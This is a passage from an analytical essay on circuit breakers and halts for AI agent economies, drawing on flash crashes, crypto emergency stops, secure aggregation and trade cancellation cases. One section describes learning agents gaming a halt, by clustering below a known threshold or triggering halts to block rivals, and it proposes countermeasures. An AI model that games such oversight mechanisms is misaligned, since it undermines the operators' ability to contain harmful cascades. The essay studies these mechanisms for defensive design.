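A halt should give someone who can steady the situation time to arrive. *The deeds of speed* (Kårvik, Noss and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a simulated currency market. Fast traders sold as the price fell and fast market makers withdrew, while a slower trader who knew what the currency was worth arrived too late to stop the crash. The paper then added a five-minute halt after any unusually large price move within one minute. For five minutes after the halt, every type of trader had the same chance of trading. Flash crashes became less common, partly because of this slower restart, so the result doesn't show that a pause alone would be enough.

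With AI agents, the slow participant may be a person who has to inspect a suspicious software package, which would take longer than five minutes. The five-second pause of 2010 worked because conventional programs could return to trading almost at once, but the trading agents that Wang and Saxena timed needed at least four minutes to reach a decision.

Long halts also cause problems because work piles up. Suppose agents send a service 1,000 tasks a minute and it can process 1,200. A 15-minute halt leaves 15,000 tasks waiting. After it restarts, the service can clear only 200 of them a minute on top of the new tasks, so it needs another 75 minutes to catch up. If agents resend unanswered tasks, the queue could be far longer.

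Exchanges have moved away from ending halts based on time alone. On 24 August 2015, 79 securities on one exchange had five or more halts each. A participant told Wilson and colleagues that the market needed "not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt", one that ends when enough buyers and sellers have returned. At the time, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if a security's main exchange had not reopened it. In January 2017 the SEC approved a change that makes them wait for the main exchange (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment*, 2017). The change includes an exception for technical faults at the main exchange, which could otherwise keep a security closed everywhere.

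An agent marketplace could similarly combine a minimum time with a condition, such as keeping a package unavailable for at least ten minutes and until a reviewer has checked it. It would also need a rule for when the reviewer doesn't answer. It might be reasonable to resume a meeting-booking service gradually after an hour, but if a package may contain a backdoor, it would be safer to keep it unavailable.

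### How activity restarts

*Traders, Start Your Engines*, an article from the investment fund trade body ICI, reports that some of the halts in August 2015 began within a minute of trading resuming. Exchanges differed in how they set the first price after a halt and in how they treated waiting orders. Some sent the orders back to brokers, while others kept them until the main exchange reopened. A market maker couldn't easily tell how many orders would return or where.

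New price bands also arrived a few thousandths of a second after trading restarted. More than 4,000 trades took place outside the bands that day, just after securities had opened or reopened. The 2017 rules prohibit trading after a pause until bands are in place. An agent system could have the same problem if agents reconnect before their spending limits have reloaded, so the limits should reload first.

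The operator must next decide what to do with requests that were waiting. Many will be out of date, such as a bid for a machine that the agent's user no longer needs. The operator can let old requests expire and require agents to send new ones based on current information. It can then collect requests for a few minutes and process them as a group, much as an exchange's opening auction does, so that an agent that responds in the first millisecond has no advantage over one that takes two minutes.

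Where there is nothing to auction, the operator could reconnect a random 10% of agents every few minutes and check the triggering ratio after each batch. If the ratio rises towards 1 after the third batch, the operator can stop reconnecting agents while 70% are still disconnected. This assumes that a small group behaves as the full population will. A cascade that needs 80% of the agents to start would appear only near the end, so the operator needs to watch the last batches as closely as the first.

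### A tiered breaker for agents

A circuit breaker can respond in stages. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes a response that starts with higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents or parts of a market and can escalate to a pause on all non-essential activity. Elsewhere the paper recommends quarantining agents that cross certain thresholds, which would act as a local pause between those two levels. After a halt, full activity would resume only once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

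| Step | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher transaction costs | Makes each message or order more expensive | Agents with large budgets may ignore it |
| Rate limits | Caps how often an agent can act | May delay a cascade without shrinking it |
| Local pause | Cuts off a group of agents or one market | Can break links with markets that stay open |
| Full pause | Stops all non-essential activity | False alarms are very expensive |

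Even a tiny fee per request could discourage some runaway behaviour. In Anthropic's queue experiment, agents made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted. At a tenth of a cent each, those requests would have cost $2,400, or more than $20 per accepted job. But a fee changes behaviour only if the agent takes its costs into account. Even then, an agent that expects to lose $10,000 by waiting will pay a few dollars to act first.

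Rate limits mostly delay a cascade. Suppose each round of reactions is 1.5 times as large as the one before and takes a minute. After ten minutes, a round is about 58 times as large as the original event. If a rate limit stretches each round to five minutes, only two rounds fit into those ten minutes, and the second is 2.25 times as large as the original. Each round still grows by the same factor, so the cascade will continue unless someone uses the extra time to find the cause, or the system drops the delayed requests instead of saving them.

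Small steps may also weaken the magnet effect, because a slightly higher fee disrupts an agent less than a complete shutdown. Tomašev and colleagues don't test the tiers, so how well they would work is unknown. Someone also needs to define "non-essential" before an emergency. An agent that orders a hospital's medicines should presumably keep working, but if the hospital decides what counts as essential, every other deployer will want to decide too.

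### When agents learn how the halt works

An agent that learns may adapt its behavior to the breaker. A thousand agents might all settle just below a known threshold, as described earlier. An agent could also deliberately push activity over the threshold to stop a rival from completing a purchase, then save up its own requests for the restart.

Random thresholds are one possible answer. Suppose a halt normally starts when an agent's group sends 100 messages a minute. The operator could instead draw a new threshold between 80 and 120 every hour, with each value equally likely. A group that stays at 99 would then have a 47.5% chance of being above the threshold each hour, and would have to stay below 80 to be certain of avoiding a halt. Agents could still gather just below a limit, but that limit would be lower and safer. Honest groups would be halted too, and one that needs 90 messages a minute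 would be halted in a quarter of all hours.

Random thresholds might also spread out the magnet effect. Agents couldn't rush to act just before a known threshold of 100, but cautious ones might start rushing at 80. Varying the length of the halt by a few minutes would make it harder to prepare an order for the instant it ends, and processing requests in groups would remove most of the reward for doing so.

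Using several signals makes a halt harder to game only if the rule combines them well. If any one of three signals can start a halt, an agent has to keep all three low to avoid it, but false alarms are more common. Requiring all three reduces false alarms but lets an agent avoid the halt by keeping just one signal low. A compromise is to let any one signal raise costs or slow agents down, and require at least two for a full pause. To discourage agents from triggering halts deliberately, the operator could keep those that contributed most to a halt on lower limits after the others have restarted.

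The simulation by Kårvik and colleagues can't show whether such measures would work, because its traders follow fixed rules. The researchers warn that real traders might change their behaviour in response to a circuit breaker. A better test would let agents learn for weeks in a simulated market with the breaker on. If 300 groups then send between 95 and 99 messages a minute, and only 20 send between 90 and 94, the first set has probably learned where the threshold is. The operator could run the same check on live activity after every major model update.

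## Placing a halt where there is no central exchange

A stock exchange can halt trading in a share because every order passes through that exchange or through others that follow the same rules. Nobody can do this for currencies or cryptocurrencies, which trade in many places at once. Probably nobody will be able to halt all dealings between agents that work across many services either, so a designer needs to know what happens when one venue stops and the rest carry on.

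### The fall in sterling in October 2016

In the spot market, traders exchange one currency for another at today's price, either in private deals with banks and other dealers or on competing electronic platforms. Currency futures trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which in 2016 could pause futures trading but had no control over the main spot platforms.

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar, then recovered most of the loss within ten minutes. The BIS Markets Committee's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) attributes the fall to a combination of causes, including the quiet time of day and sales by firms that had to hedge options. Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound* reproduces much of the report's timeline. In eight seconds of heavy selling, the pound dropped from $1.2600 to $1.2494, but the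 gap between bid and offer prices hardly changed. At about that time, CME's automatic safeguard paused sterling futures for ten seconds because the price had moved so far in the previous two seconds. Spot trading continued, but the bid-offer gap there widened sharply. The pound fell from $1.24 to $1.22, then to $1.20 within 30 seconds, according to Business Insider's *Inexperienced traders and electronic trading systems helped caused the pound's 'flash crash'* (2017).

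The pause may have made the fall worse. Some dealers in the spot market use futures prices to help set their own, so when futures trading stopped they had less information and withdrew. In *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018) calculated that the selling they could observe should have moved the price by between 1.03% and 2.87%. The fall of 1.8% in the first 15 seconds fits that range, but the full fall of nearly 10% doesn't, so a shortage of buyers must explain much of it. By 00:07:17 there were almost no orders to buy on the platform they studied. They mention the futures pause and the lower risk limits of night staff as possible reasons for the shortage, but say it is hard to know how much each contributed.

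Dealers also lost the ability to pass on what they bought. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) examined trades in sterling forwards, which are private contracts to exchange currency at a later date. Dealers normally sell on to other dealers much of what they buy from clients. During the crash, trade between dealers fell from 61% of all transactions to 2%, and dealers could hedge only 31% of their client trades. A dealer who bought £10 million from a client might therefore have had to hold it while the price fell. Dealers' trading volume dropped to less than 1% of normal. Hedge funds and asset managers bought instead, but at worse prices. The paper also found that trouble spread in both directions between the forwards and spot markets, because dealers in each were watching the other.

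Reports differed on how far the pound had fallen. The low was $1.12 or $1.06, depending on the data provider, and The Independent reported $1.15. A circuit breaker set at $1.10 would have been triggered by the $1.06 figure but not by the other two.

The lasting damage was small. In BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, noted that no systemically important institution suffered material losses and that other markets were barely affected.

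### An eleven-hour outage

A later accident gives better evidence about what a halt does by itself. On 28 November 2025, a data centre near Chicago overheated and CME was down for about 11 hours. By then CME also owned EBS, the main spot platform for euros against dollars, so EBS stopped too. Barthe, Frei and Maag (2026) used the outage as a natural experiment in *How resilient are decentralised markets?* Some currencies lost both their futures and their main spot platform, some lost only the futures, and others lost neither. The table gives their results as John reports them in *Currency trading costs jumped during November's CME outage, SNB report says*.

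| Currencies | What stopped | Gap between bid and offer prices |
|---|---|---|
| Euro/dollar | Futures and main spot platform | 3 to 8 times as wide |
| Sterling/dollar and similar pairs | Futures; the main spot platform stayed open | 2 to 5 times as wide |
| Pairs with no CME futures, traded mainly on a rival platform | Neither | No change |

The outage came on the day after Thanksgiving, when US trading is thin, but that can't explain why the last group was unaffected. Losing the futures seems to have caused most of the damage. One of the researchers told a meeting of Swiss currency traders that futures matter more for setting prices than the main spot platforms, according to the Swiss FX Committee's *Minutes* (2026). Yet futures are only about 2% of the volume, according to *CME outage sparks FX soul search*.

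People could still trade currencies throughout the outage, though at a higher cost, and there was no crash. A halt at one venue therefore doesn't have to cause a panic, and other venues can keep a market going. The 2016 pause was dangerous because it came during heavy selling, when dealers most needed a reliable price.

In an agent economy, then, a service's share of the traffic is a poor guide to what will happen if it stops. A price-comparison service might handle no purchases, but if thousands of agents consult it before buying, halting it could disrupt every marketplace they use. An operator that has to stop trading could keep publishing agents' waiting bids and offers, so that agents elsewhere still have prices to refer to.

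### Halts in cryptocurrency markets

Cryptocurrency exchanges trade around the clock, and no circuit breaker covers them all. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and prices fell steeply. Many traders had borrowed to buy. When a borrower's collateral no longer covers the loan, the exchange automatically closes, or liquidates, the position. CoinGlass, a data firm, counted more than $19 billion of liquidations within a day.

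Each exchange followed its own rules, but its forced sales lowered prices on the others. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to a dollar on other major venues. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own prices, so the fall there led to more liquidations. Any exchange could have halted its own trading, but a trader who had bought on one exchange and sold short on another to offset the risk would then have been unable to adjust one half of the position while the other half could still be liquidated.

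Some cryptocurrency systems have an emergency stop. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, whose operators are called validators. If enough validators refuse to process transactions, they can freeze an account or stop the whole chain. Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and can hold money, sometimes include a pause function. The people who can use it are often called guardians.

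| Case | Who acted | What they stopped | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Smart Chain, October 2022 | Validators, coordinated by the chain's developers | The whole chain, after a thief created about $570 million of tokens | Roughly $100 million had already left |
| Sui, May 2025 | Validators | Accounts holding about $160 million stolen from Cetus, an exchange | About $60 million had moved to another blockchain |
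| Balancer, November 2025 | The exchange's emergency team | The pools of money that it could still pause | Older pools whose pause function had expired |

These halts saved a lot of money, but none was fast enough to prevent losses entirely. BNB Smart Chain could be halted partly because it had only 26 active validators, few enough to contact in an emergency. A chain with thousands of independent validators would be much harder to stop, whether the reason for stopping it was good or bad.

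Many users choose a blockchain because they believe nobody can block their transactions. When Sui's validators froze the thief's accounts, critics objected that the same people could freeze anyone's. Balancer's designers had limited this power by making the pause function in its older contracts expire, so when thieves found a flaw years later, nobody could pause the affected pools. A designer who limits an emergency stop to prevent misuse has to accept some risk that it will be unavailable when it is needed.

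### Where a circuit breaker for agents could sit

A halt has to act at a point that the agents' activity passes through. The table compares seven candidate points. Each entry describes a typical service of its kind, and particular firms will differ.

| Control point | What it sees | What it can stop | How agents could avoid it | Harmless activity it would stop | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
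| Model provider | Requests to its models, including many plans and tool requests | Every agent that uses those models | Switch to another provider, or run a model privately | Tutoring, office work and anything else on the same model | The provider, under its terms of service |
| Cloud host | Computing and network use, but rarely its purpose | Programs on its machines | Keep a copy ready with another host | Websites and databases in the same account | The host, under its contracts |
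| Agent marketplace | Orders and deals on its own site | Those orders and deals | Use a rival or deal directly | Ordinary purchases | The operator, under its membership rules |
| Payment network | Payer, payee and amount, but often not the reason | Payments it carries | Use another network, credit or cryptocurrency | Bills and wages, if it can't identify agents | The network and its member banks |
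| Identity registry | Who owns each agent, but little about what it does | Access to services that check the registry | Use services that don't check | Everything else the agent does under that identity | The registry's operator, if the services accept its decisions |
| Communication protocol | Nothing by itself; gateways that use it see messages | Messages at gateways that enforce a halt | Use a different protocol or gateway | Cancellations and warnings between agents | Nobody can order a halt; a standards body can only change the rules |
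| Smart contract | Calls to the contract and the public ledger | Functions that its designers made pausable | Use another contract, or a copy of this one | Withdrawals and repayments | Whoever holds the pause keys |

Model providers would probably have the widest reach, but a complete halt by the largest provider would cut off all its users, most of whom are not running trading agents. A provider could reduce the disruption by refusing only certain tool requests, such as new payments, while the model continued to answer questions. The provider would still be unable to tell whether a payment it had already allowed had gone through.

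The registry in the table follows a proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Every agent, including any created by another agent, would have an identifier that nobody can forge, tied to its owner's verified legal identity. If an agent broke the rules, the market could revoke its credentials and freeze money it had deposited as a guarantee. The speed of revocation depends on how often other services check the registry. If they check once an hour, an agent could keep working for up to an hour after losing its credentials.

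Protocols such as Agent2Agent, a standard format for messages between agents, are the weakest place for a halt because their developers don't carry the messages. They could add a stop signal to the next version, but an agent could ignore it unless a gateway between agents enforced it.

A smart contract can withhold payment until an agent has met the contract's conditions, but a simple program can't tell whether a legal summary or a piece of software is any good. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that an AI judge could decide whether the work meets those conditions. If the judge is wrong or an agent deceives it, the contract will automatically carry out the wrong decision.

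The best place for a halt depends on the kind of harm. A payment network is a good place to stop a wave of unwanted purchases, but it can't stop coding agents from passing faulty software to each other for free. The package registry that distributes the software would be a better place to stop that. In general, the halt should come just before the step that is hardest to undo, at a service that most of the agents can't easily replace. The firm that runs the service also has to be willing to act, and it may hesitate if it could be liable for a mistaken halt.

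### A halt that covers only part of the traffic

Suppose agents make 1,000 payments a minute and one payment network carries 600 of them. The network detects runaway purchases and stops all the agent payments it carries. If a third of those, 200 a minute, move to other networks, the halt blocks 400 payments a minute, or 40% of the total.

The other networks now have to process 600 payments a minute instead of 400, an increase of 50%. If they can't handle that many, they may fail too, and the halt will have stopped far more payments than its designer intended.

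Stopping 40% of payments could still end the cascade. Suppose the loop gain was 1.5 before the halt, meaning that each payment led agents to attempt 1.5 more on average. If 40% of those attempts fail, the gain drops to 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Each round of payments is then smaller than the last, and the cascade slowly dies out. The result depends heavily on how many payments move.

| Share of halted payments that move | Share of all payments that stop | Extra load on other networks | Loop gain, if it was 1.5 |
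|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | None | 0.6 |
| One-third | 40% | 50% | 0.9 |
| Half | 30% | 75% | 1.05 |
| Two-thirds | 20% | 100% | 1.2 |

With a loop gain of 1.5, the halt fails if more than about 44% of the payments move to another network. The calculation also assumes that the payments that move are typical, but the agents with a second payment network ready may be the fastest and best funded, whose purchases cause the strongest reactions.

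A second halt could work less well than the first if agents learn. A deployer whose agent was stuck for an hour has good reason to add another payment method, and an agent might arrange one by itself. If the share of agents that move elsewhere during a halt then rises from one-third to two-thirds, a halt that ended the first cascade would not end the next one.

Two networks halting payments together would be much more effective. If a second network carries 300 of the 1,000 payments and stops them at the same moment, the networks still running are those that normally carry only a tenth of the traffic. Agents could try to switch to them, but they could hardly handle several times their usual load. Coordinating such a halt is difficult because each network sees only its own payments, and competitors are reluctant to show each other their customers' transactions.

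### Triggering a halt from private totals

Kohli proposes a way for competing investment platforms to share a warning without sharing their clients' trades. Each platform adds up its clients' trades and disguises the total. A supervisor combines the disguised totals and learns only the sum for the whole market. If the sum is too high, the supervisor tells all the platforms to limit their agents' trading.

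The disguise uses a method called secure aggregation. In a simplified example, platform A's clients sell a total of $30 million of shares, B's sell $50 million, and C's buy $10 million, which counts as −10. Each pair of platforms agrees on a secret random number, which one platform adds to its total and the other subtracts from its own.

| Platform | True total | Secret numbers | What it reports |
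|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | +17 (with B), +5 (with C) | 52 |
| B | 50 | −17 (with A), +42 (with C) | 75 |
| C | −10 | −5 (with A), −42 (with B) | −57 |
| Sum | 70 | 0 | 70 |

No one can learn anything useful about any one platform from the reported numbers, but the secret numbers cancel out when the reports are added, so the sum is correct. Real systems use much larger random numbers and can still work if a platform drops out partway through.

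Even a correct sum might reveal something about a very large client, so Kohli limits how much any one client can add to the total, then adds random noise to the result. Hiding one client takes the same amount of noise however many clients there are. That noise hardly matters with ten million clients, but with a hundred thousand it can trigger the breaker by mistake.

Kohli tested this in the simulated market described earlier, using the cap on agents' share of trading as the breaker. With exact totals, the cap reduced the worst market-wide falls by 41% in these runs. The table shows the results with private totals under the strictest privacy setting.

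| Clients | Change in worst market-wide falls | Extra days on which the breaker started |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −24% | About 23 in every 100 |
| 1 million | −42% | None |
| 10 million | −41% | None |

With 100,000 clients and a much looser privacy setting, the reduction was 39%, with fewer than three extra days per 100. A small group of platforms would have to choose between weaker privacy and frequent false halts.

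Payment networks could use the same method to count agents' purchases, and software registries to count new packages, as long as they all count the same way. But Kohli's breaker uses one total a day, which is too slow for a cascade that lasts minutes. Publishing a total every minute of a 390-minute trading day would reveal much more about each client over time. Under Kohli's formula, keeping the same privacy would require nearly 20 times as much noise (√390). That much noise might be acceptable with hundreds of millions of clients, but not with one million.

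Secure aggregation also makes cheating harder to spot. A platform that wanted to avoid a halt could report a total that was too low, and nobody could check it without seeing the platform's records. Dishonest platforms could also work together to uncover another platform's total. If A and B in the example shared their true totals, they could subtract their combined 80 from the overall 70 and work out that C's was −10. Kohli's privacy analysis assumes that the platforms run the system correctly and doesn't deal with collusion beyond the usual assumptions. The method also leaves out any platform that refuses to join, and agents could move there during a halt. A regulator could require large platforms to take part, but this would be much easier in finance than in a market for software tasks.

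### Separating agents from the human economy

Another approach is to keep agents in a market of their own, so that a failure there does less damage elsewhere. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a market with a controlled boundary. Agents would get outside information only through approved gateways, and a person might have to approve payments, messages or code before they affected the outside world. Barriers inside the market would also separate groups of agents, so that, for example, an agent that runs code couldn't directly contact one that handles private data.

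Tomašev and colleagues suggest in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agents could also have their own currency. Suppose agents hold credits worth $100 million, and a single exchange office converts at most $2 million of them into dollars each day. If the agent market collapsed, this limit would slow the flow of money out through the office and give the authorities time to act. The office would also be an obvious place to put a halt. But owners who feared a collapse would rush to convert their credits first, much as investors may rush to sell before a trading halt. A firm that had counted on its credits to pay wages could also fail, even if no money left the agent market.

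The main drawback of a boundary is that it makes agents less useful. An agent that can't pay a hotel can't book a holiday, but any gateway that lets it pay is also a route for failures to spread. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls this the leakage problem. It recommends testing different designs on narrow, easily controlled uses first, without settling how open the boundary should be. The boundary would also be hard to maintain. If one shop accepted agents directly from the outside economy, it might attract customers from shops that obeyed the rules, and others would soon copy it.

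Brunnermeier would divide financial markets into two venues, one for slow, simple orders and one for fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, people could still trade on the slow one, an arrangement he compares to the watertight compartments in a ship. The split would also make a kill switch for AI trading more credible. Without a fallback, he argues, authorities might not dare to use one, because the programs they switched off could be supplying most of the market's liquidity. Human traders could not suddenly replace automated market makers, just as cash could not replace electronic payments overnight. With two venues, the regulator could close the fast one and let essential trades move to the slow one.

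This would make ordinary trading more expensive, since splitting a market leaves fewer buyers and sellers in each part. Brunnermeier accepts that drawback in order to limit a crisis. The slow venue would need enough regular business to keep human traders in practice. If it handled 5% of trading on a normal day, it would probably struggle to handle even a quarter in an emergency.

The currency markets suggest that problems would also spread between the separated venues. In 2016 disruption spread between sterling forwards and the spot market because dealers watched both, and in 2025 trading costs rose on platforms that never stopped. People on the slow venue would almost certainly look at prices on the fast one. If the fast venue closed, the slow one might stay open but become very expensive to use. Keeping AI out of the slow venue would also be hard, since a person could ask an AI model what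 to buy and then type in the order.

A fallback can still be valuable if it is slow. A hospital that normally lets an agent order its medicines could keep a supplier's phone number and a staff member who knows how to order by hand. The order might take an hour instead of a second, but a halt on agents' purchases would no longer threaten patients. This kind of fallback needs no agreement across the economy, so it is probably the easiest to introduce.

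### The case against a central stop

A central stop would give whoever controls it a lot of power. A government that could halt agents during a cascade could also halt those working for a newspaper or an opposition party. A company could halt a rival's agents and call it a safety measure. This is a serious objection even if the first people to hold the power are honest, because their successors may not be.

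The halt would also attract attackers. Someone who stole the right passwords could shut down a large part of the economy at once. If the halt starts when activity passes a known level, an attacker could also trigger it without passwords by faking enough activity.

One safeguard is to divide the power to order a halt among several organisations. Suppose nine organisations each hold a key and any five can order a halt. A thief would have to steal five keys, and no organisation could act alone. But a halt may be needed in the middle of the night. If each organisation has a 70% chance of answering within ten minutes, independently of the others, at least five will answer in time in about 90% of emergencies. Requiring seven keys would make misuse harder, but enough organisations would then answer in time in only 46% of emergencies.

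It also helps to make halts expire. A small group could be allowed to stop activity for ten minutes, while a longer halt would need wider approval and a public explanation. A mistaken or malicious halt would then end by itself unless others supported it. The group would keep its power to halt activity in future emergencies, whereas Balancer let the power itself expire.

A more practical objection is that it may be impossible to halt the most dangerous agents. Some developers publish the files needed to run their models. Anyone with suitable computers can download one of these open-weight models and run an agent on it without a model provider or cloud host that could switch it off. Such an agent usually still needs other people's services, though. A marketplace can refuse its orders, a bank its payments and a software registry its packages. These refusals don't stop the agent, but they limit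 what it can do to others.

A halt works less well against private agents that trade only with each other and pay in cryptocurrency, because they could keep trading through it. That might not matter much if they had few dealings with anyone else. But if halts on ordinary services pushed more agents to join them, frequent halts could create a large market that nobody could stop. This is a strong reason to keep halts rare and narrow.

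The objections are strongest against a single switch for everything and weaker against a marketplace that can pause its own orders for five minutes, since its members have agreed to its rules and can leave. Several services could each keep a limited power like this and respond to a shared warning, such as Kohli's private total. An attacker would then have to defeat many separate systems, and one operator's mistake would affect only its own users. The response would be slower than a single switch, and some agents would get through. That is probably a good tradeoff when people can repair the harm afterwards, but a much worse one when a single missed action could be catastrophic. In those cases, it is safer to limit what an agent can do before it starts.

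## Reversing what agents have done

Even a well-placed halt can't undo what agents did before it started. Stock exchanges face the same problem, and they sometimes cancel trades afterwards. They did this in 2010, but the cancellations didn't cause the market's recovery, because prices recovered quickly, before the exchanges had agreed on which trades to cancel.

### Cancellations and the 2010 recovery

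Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, described the timing to Congress five days after the crash in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. The Dow reached its low at 2:47 p.m. and regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. The exchanges agreed on a rule for cancelling trades only as the markets were closing, more than an hour later. The rule covered trades between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices 60% or more away from the last price at or before 2:40.

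CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) gives an official count of 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities, 227 of which were exchange-traded funds. About 2,500 of those trades fell outside the 20-minute window, so the exchanges must have applied other rules as well. The cancelled trades within the window covered about 5 million shares, or 0.25% of the roughly 2 billion that changed hands in that time.

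The share price of Procter & Gamble, the household goods company, recovered without any help from cancelled trades. It was down 36% at its lowest point, then rose more than 25% in the next five minutes (Berman, 2010, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*). The fall was well short of the 60% cut-off for cancelling trades. Prices rose because buyers returned once firms had checked their data and systems.

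The cancellations changed who bore the losses. More than 17,000 of the cancelled trades were at prices below the 2:40 level, so most of the benefit went to sellers. Over a third of all the cancelled trades were at five cents or less. The buyer in those trades was probably a market maker whose stub quote had unexpectedly been filled, and who lost a windfall when the trade was cancelled.

Many of the people the exchanges rescued by cancelling trades were ordinary investors, even though many of the cheapest sales carried the short-sale label associated with speculators. According to the regulators' final report, as quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading, firms that fill retail customers' orders by trading on their own account often labelled these sales as short even if the customer owned the shares. Such firms were the sellers in almost half of the cancelled share volume.

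Other sellers got nothing back. If a share was worth $40 at 2:40, a sale at $15.90 was cancelled, but someone who sold at $16.10 lost $23.90. In exchange-traded funds alone, about 21,700 trades were made at prices 10% to 60% below the 2:40 level, more than all the cancelled trades combined. By a rough estimate from the official figures, those sellers received about $60 million less than their holdings had been worth at 2:40.

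A weaker version of the healing claim is more plausible. Canceling trades may have kept some investors from abandoning the market, or saved a broker from a loss that would have forced it to sell other holdings. Neither official account measures these effects.

### Fixed cut-offs and Knight Capital

Trading firms complained that the exchanges had chosen the 60% figure through an opaque process. In September 2010 the SEC approved more objective standards, initially as a trial, according to MarketWatch. If trading in a single stock priced at $25 or less was halted, exchanges would cancel trades at least 10% away from a reference price, according to *Schapiro* in Financial Planning. For more expensive stocks the cut-off was 5% or 3%. If one event disrupted more than 20 stocks, the cut-off was generally 30%.

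Knight Capital's faulty program traded in 154 stocks in August 2012, so the 30% cut-off for cancelling trades applied. Few prices had moved that far, so the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Anyone who had sold Knight a $40 share for $50 kept the extra $10. About ten years earlier, when Knight mistakenly sold a million of its own shares, officials had voided the trades, according to a Bloomberg report, *Knight’s $440 Million Loss Sealed By New Rules* (2012).

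Schapiro defended the decision to let the 2012 trades stand. She saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes, according to Financial Planning. If firms could expect exchanges to cancel their mistaken trades, they would have less reason to test their software. The people who traded with Knight also did nothing wrong.

Exchanges now rely more on preventing bad trades. Berman pointed out that price bands make erroneous trades much less likely. Since 2022, exchanges have generally let trades stand if they took place inside a working band.

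An agent marketplace could copy the fixed cut-off only if it had a reliable reference price. Without one, it could cancel payments for other easily checked reasons, such as a duplicate order or a purchase above the deployer's signed limit. Learning agents might also exploit a known cut-off. If the marketplace cancelled sales at 30% or more above the usual price, an agent might learn to wait for faulty buyers and charge them 29% more.

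### Why cancellation can drive buyers away

People who buy during a panic help to end it, and canceling their trades afterward can take away their profit. Suppose a share falls from $40 to $20 in a minute. A buyer thinks the fall is equally likely to be a mistake, in which case the price will return to $38, or a response to real bad news, in which case it will drop to $10. Buying then earns $18 or loses $10, an average gain of $4.

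If the exchange cancels the trade whenever the fall turns out to be a mistake, the buyer earns nothing in the good case and still loses $10 in the bad one, for an average loss of $5. In this example, buying stops being worthwhile once the chance of cancellation in the good case passes about 44%.

A buyer who has already resold the share does even worse. If they bought it for $15 and sold it for $35, they expect a $20 profit. When the exchange cancels only the purchase, they owe a share they no longer have. If they must pay $39 to replace it, they lose $4.

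There is some evidence that this fear mattered in 2010, because firms weighed it among other risks before they resumed trading. But they also told Berman's team that they had reached their own risk limits. Nobody has separated these effects, so it's unclear how many more buyers a better cancellation rule would have attracted. Berman did find it striking that buyers across the whole market couldn't come up with $25 million for Procter & Gamble stock when it was down 23%. The exchanges wouldn't have cancelled such purchases under the 60% rule, but buyers couldn't have known that, because the exchanges hadn't chosen the figure yet.

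Announcing the cut-off in advance deals with much of this problem. Another option is to change the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it, as some futures exchanges can. If a $40 share sold for one cent and the rules moved the price to $28, the seller would recover most of its value and the buyer would still get a 30% discount. This would also remove the sudden jump between $15.90 and $16.10.

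### *Quoine v B2C2*

A platform that reverses trades without a clear right to do so may have to pay for them. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered 13 trades between computer programs on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. B2C2, a trading firm, sold 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times their market value of about 12 bitcoin.

After a password change on 13 April 2017, an oversight left Quoine's pricing program without access to prices from other exchanges, and the program stopped placing new orders. Because Quoine supplied about 98% of the market-making trades on its own platform, the order book emptied over the next six days. The platform's software then wrongly classified two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

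B2C2's program normally set its prices from the orders on the platform. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin so that the program could keep running if there were too few orders. When the order book was nearly empty, the fallback offers became the cheapest left, and the platform's software accepted them.

Quoine's chief technology officer found out the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms of use said that a filled order was irreversible, but Quoine relied on a separate risk notice on its website, which warned that the company might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The courts held that this notice wasn't part of the contract. They also refused to read an unwritten right of cancellation into terms that made filled orders irreversible.

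Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake. The appeal judges replied that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the trades. Even if the mistake had been about the terms, B2C2 would have had to know about it for Quoine's argument to succeed. The programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They considered what he knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, in case he had learned of a mistake and let the program run to profit from it. They found that he hadn't known of any mistake.

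Four of the five judges formed the majority, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The fifth, Jonathan Mance, would have let a court set aside a contract if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen an obvious and fundamental error. In his view, it didn't matter when the mistake arose, according to Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic contracts*.

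The majority's test is hard to apply to an agent that runs on a language model, because nobody writes the agent's prices in advance and it may give different answers to the same question. Its notes might even record that the other side's offer looked like a mistake. The judges didn't have to decide whether that would count as knowledge. Mance's test can be applied without settling that, but an error is much less obvious when two agents trade something with no market price.

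A marketplace can avoid most of this uncertainty by putting a cancellation rule in the contract that every member accepts. It should also let someone independent apply the rule when the marketplace may be at fault. Quoine, for example, reversed trades that its own mistake had caused.

### The DAO theft

A blockchain may have no operator who can reverse a payment. The DAO was an investment fund run as a smart contract on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. On 17 June 2016, a thief found that the contract paid out withdrawals before reducing the customer's recorded balance. The thief's program could therefore request the same money again before the first withdrawal finished. It took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

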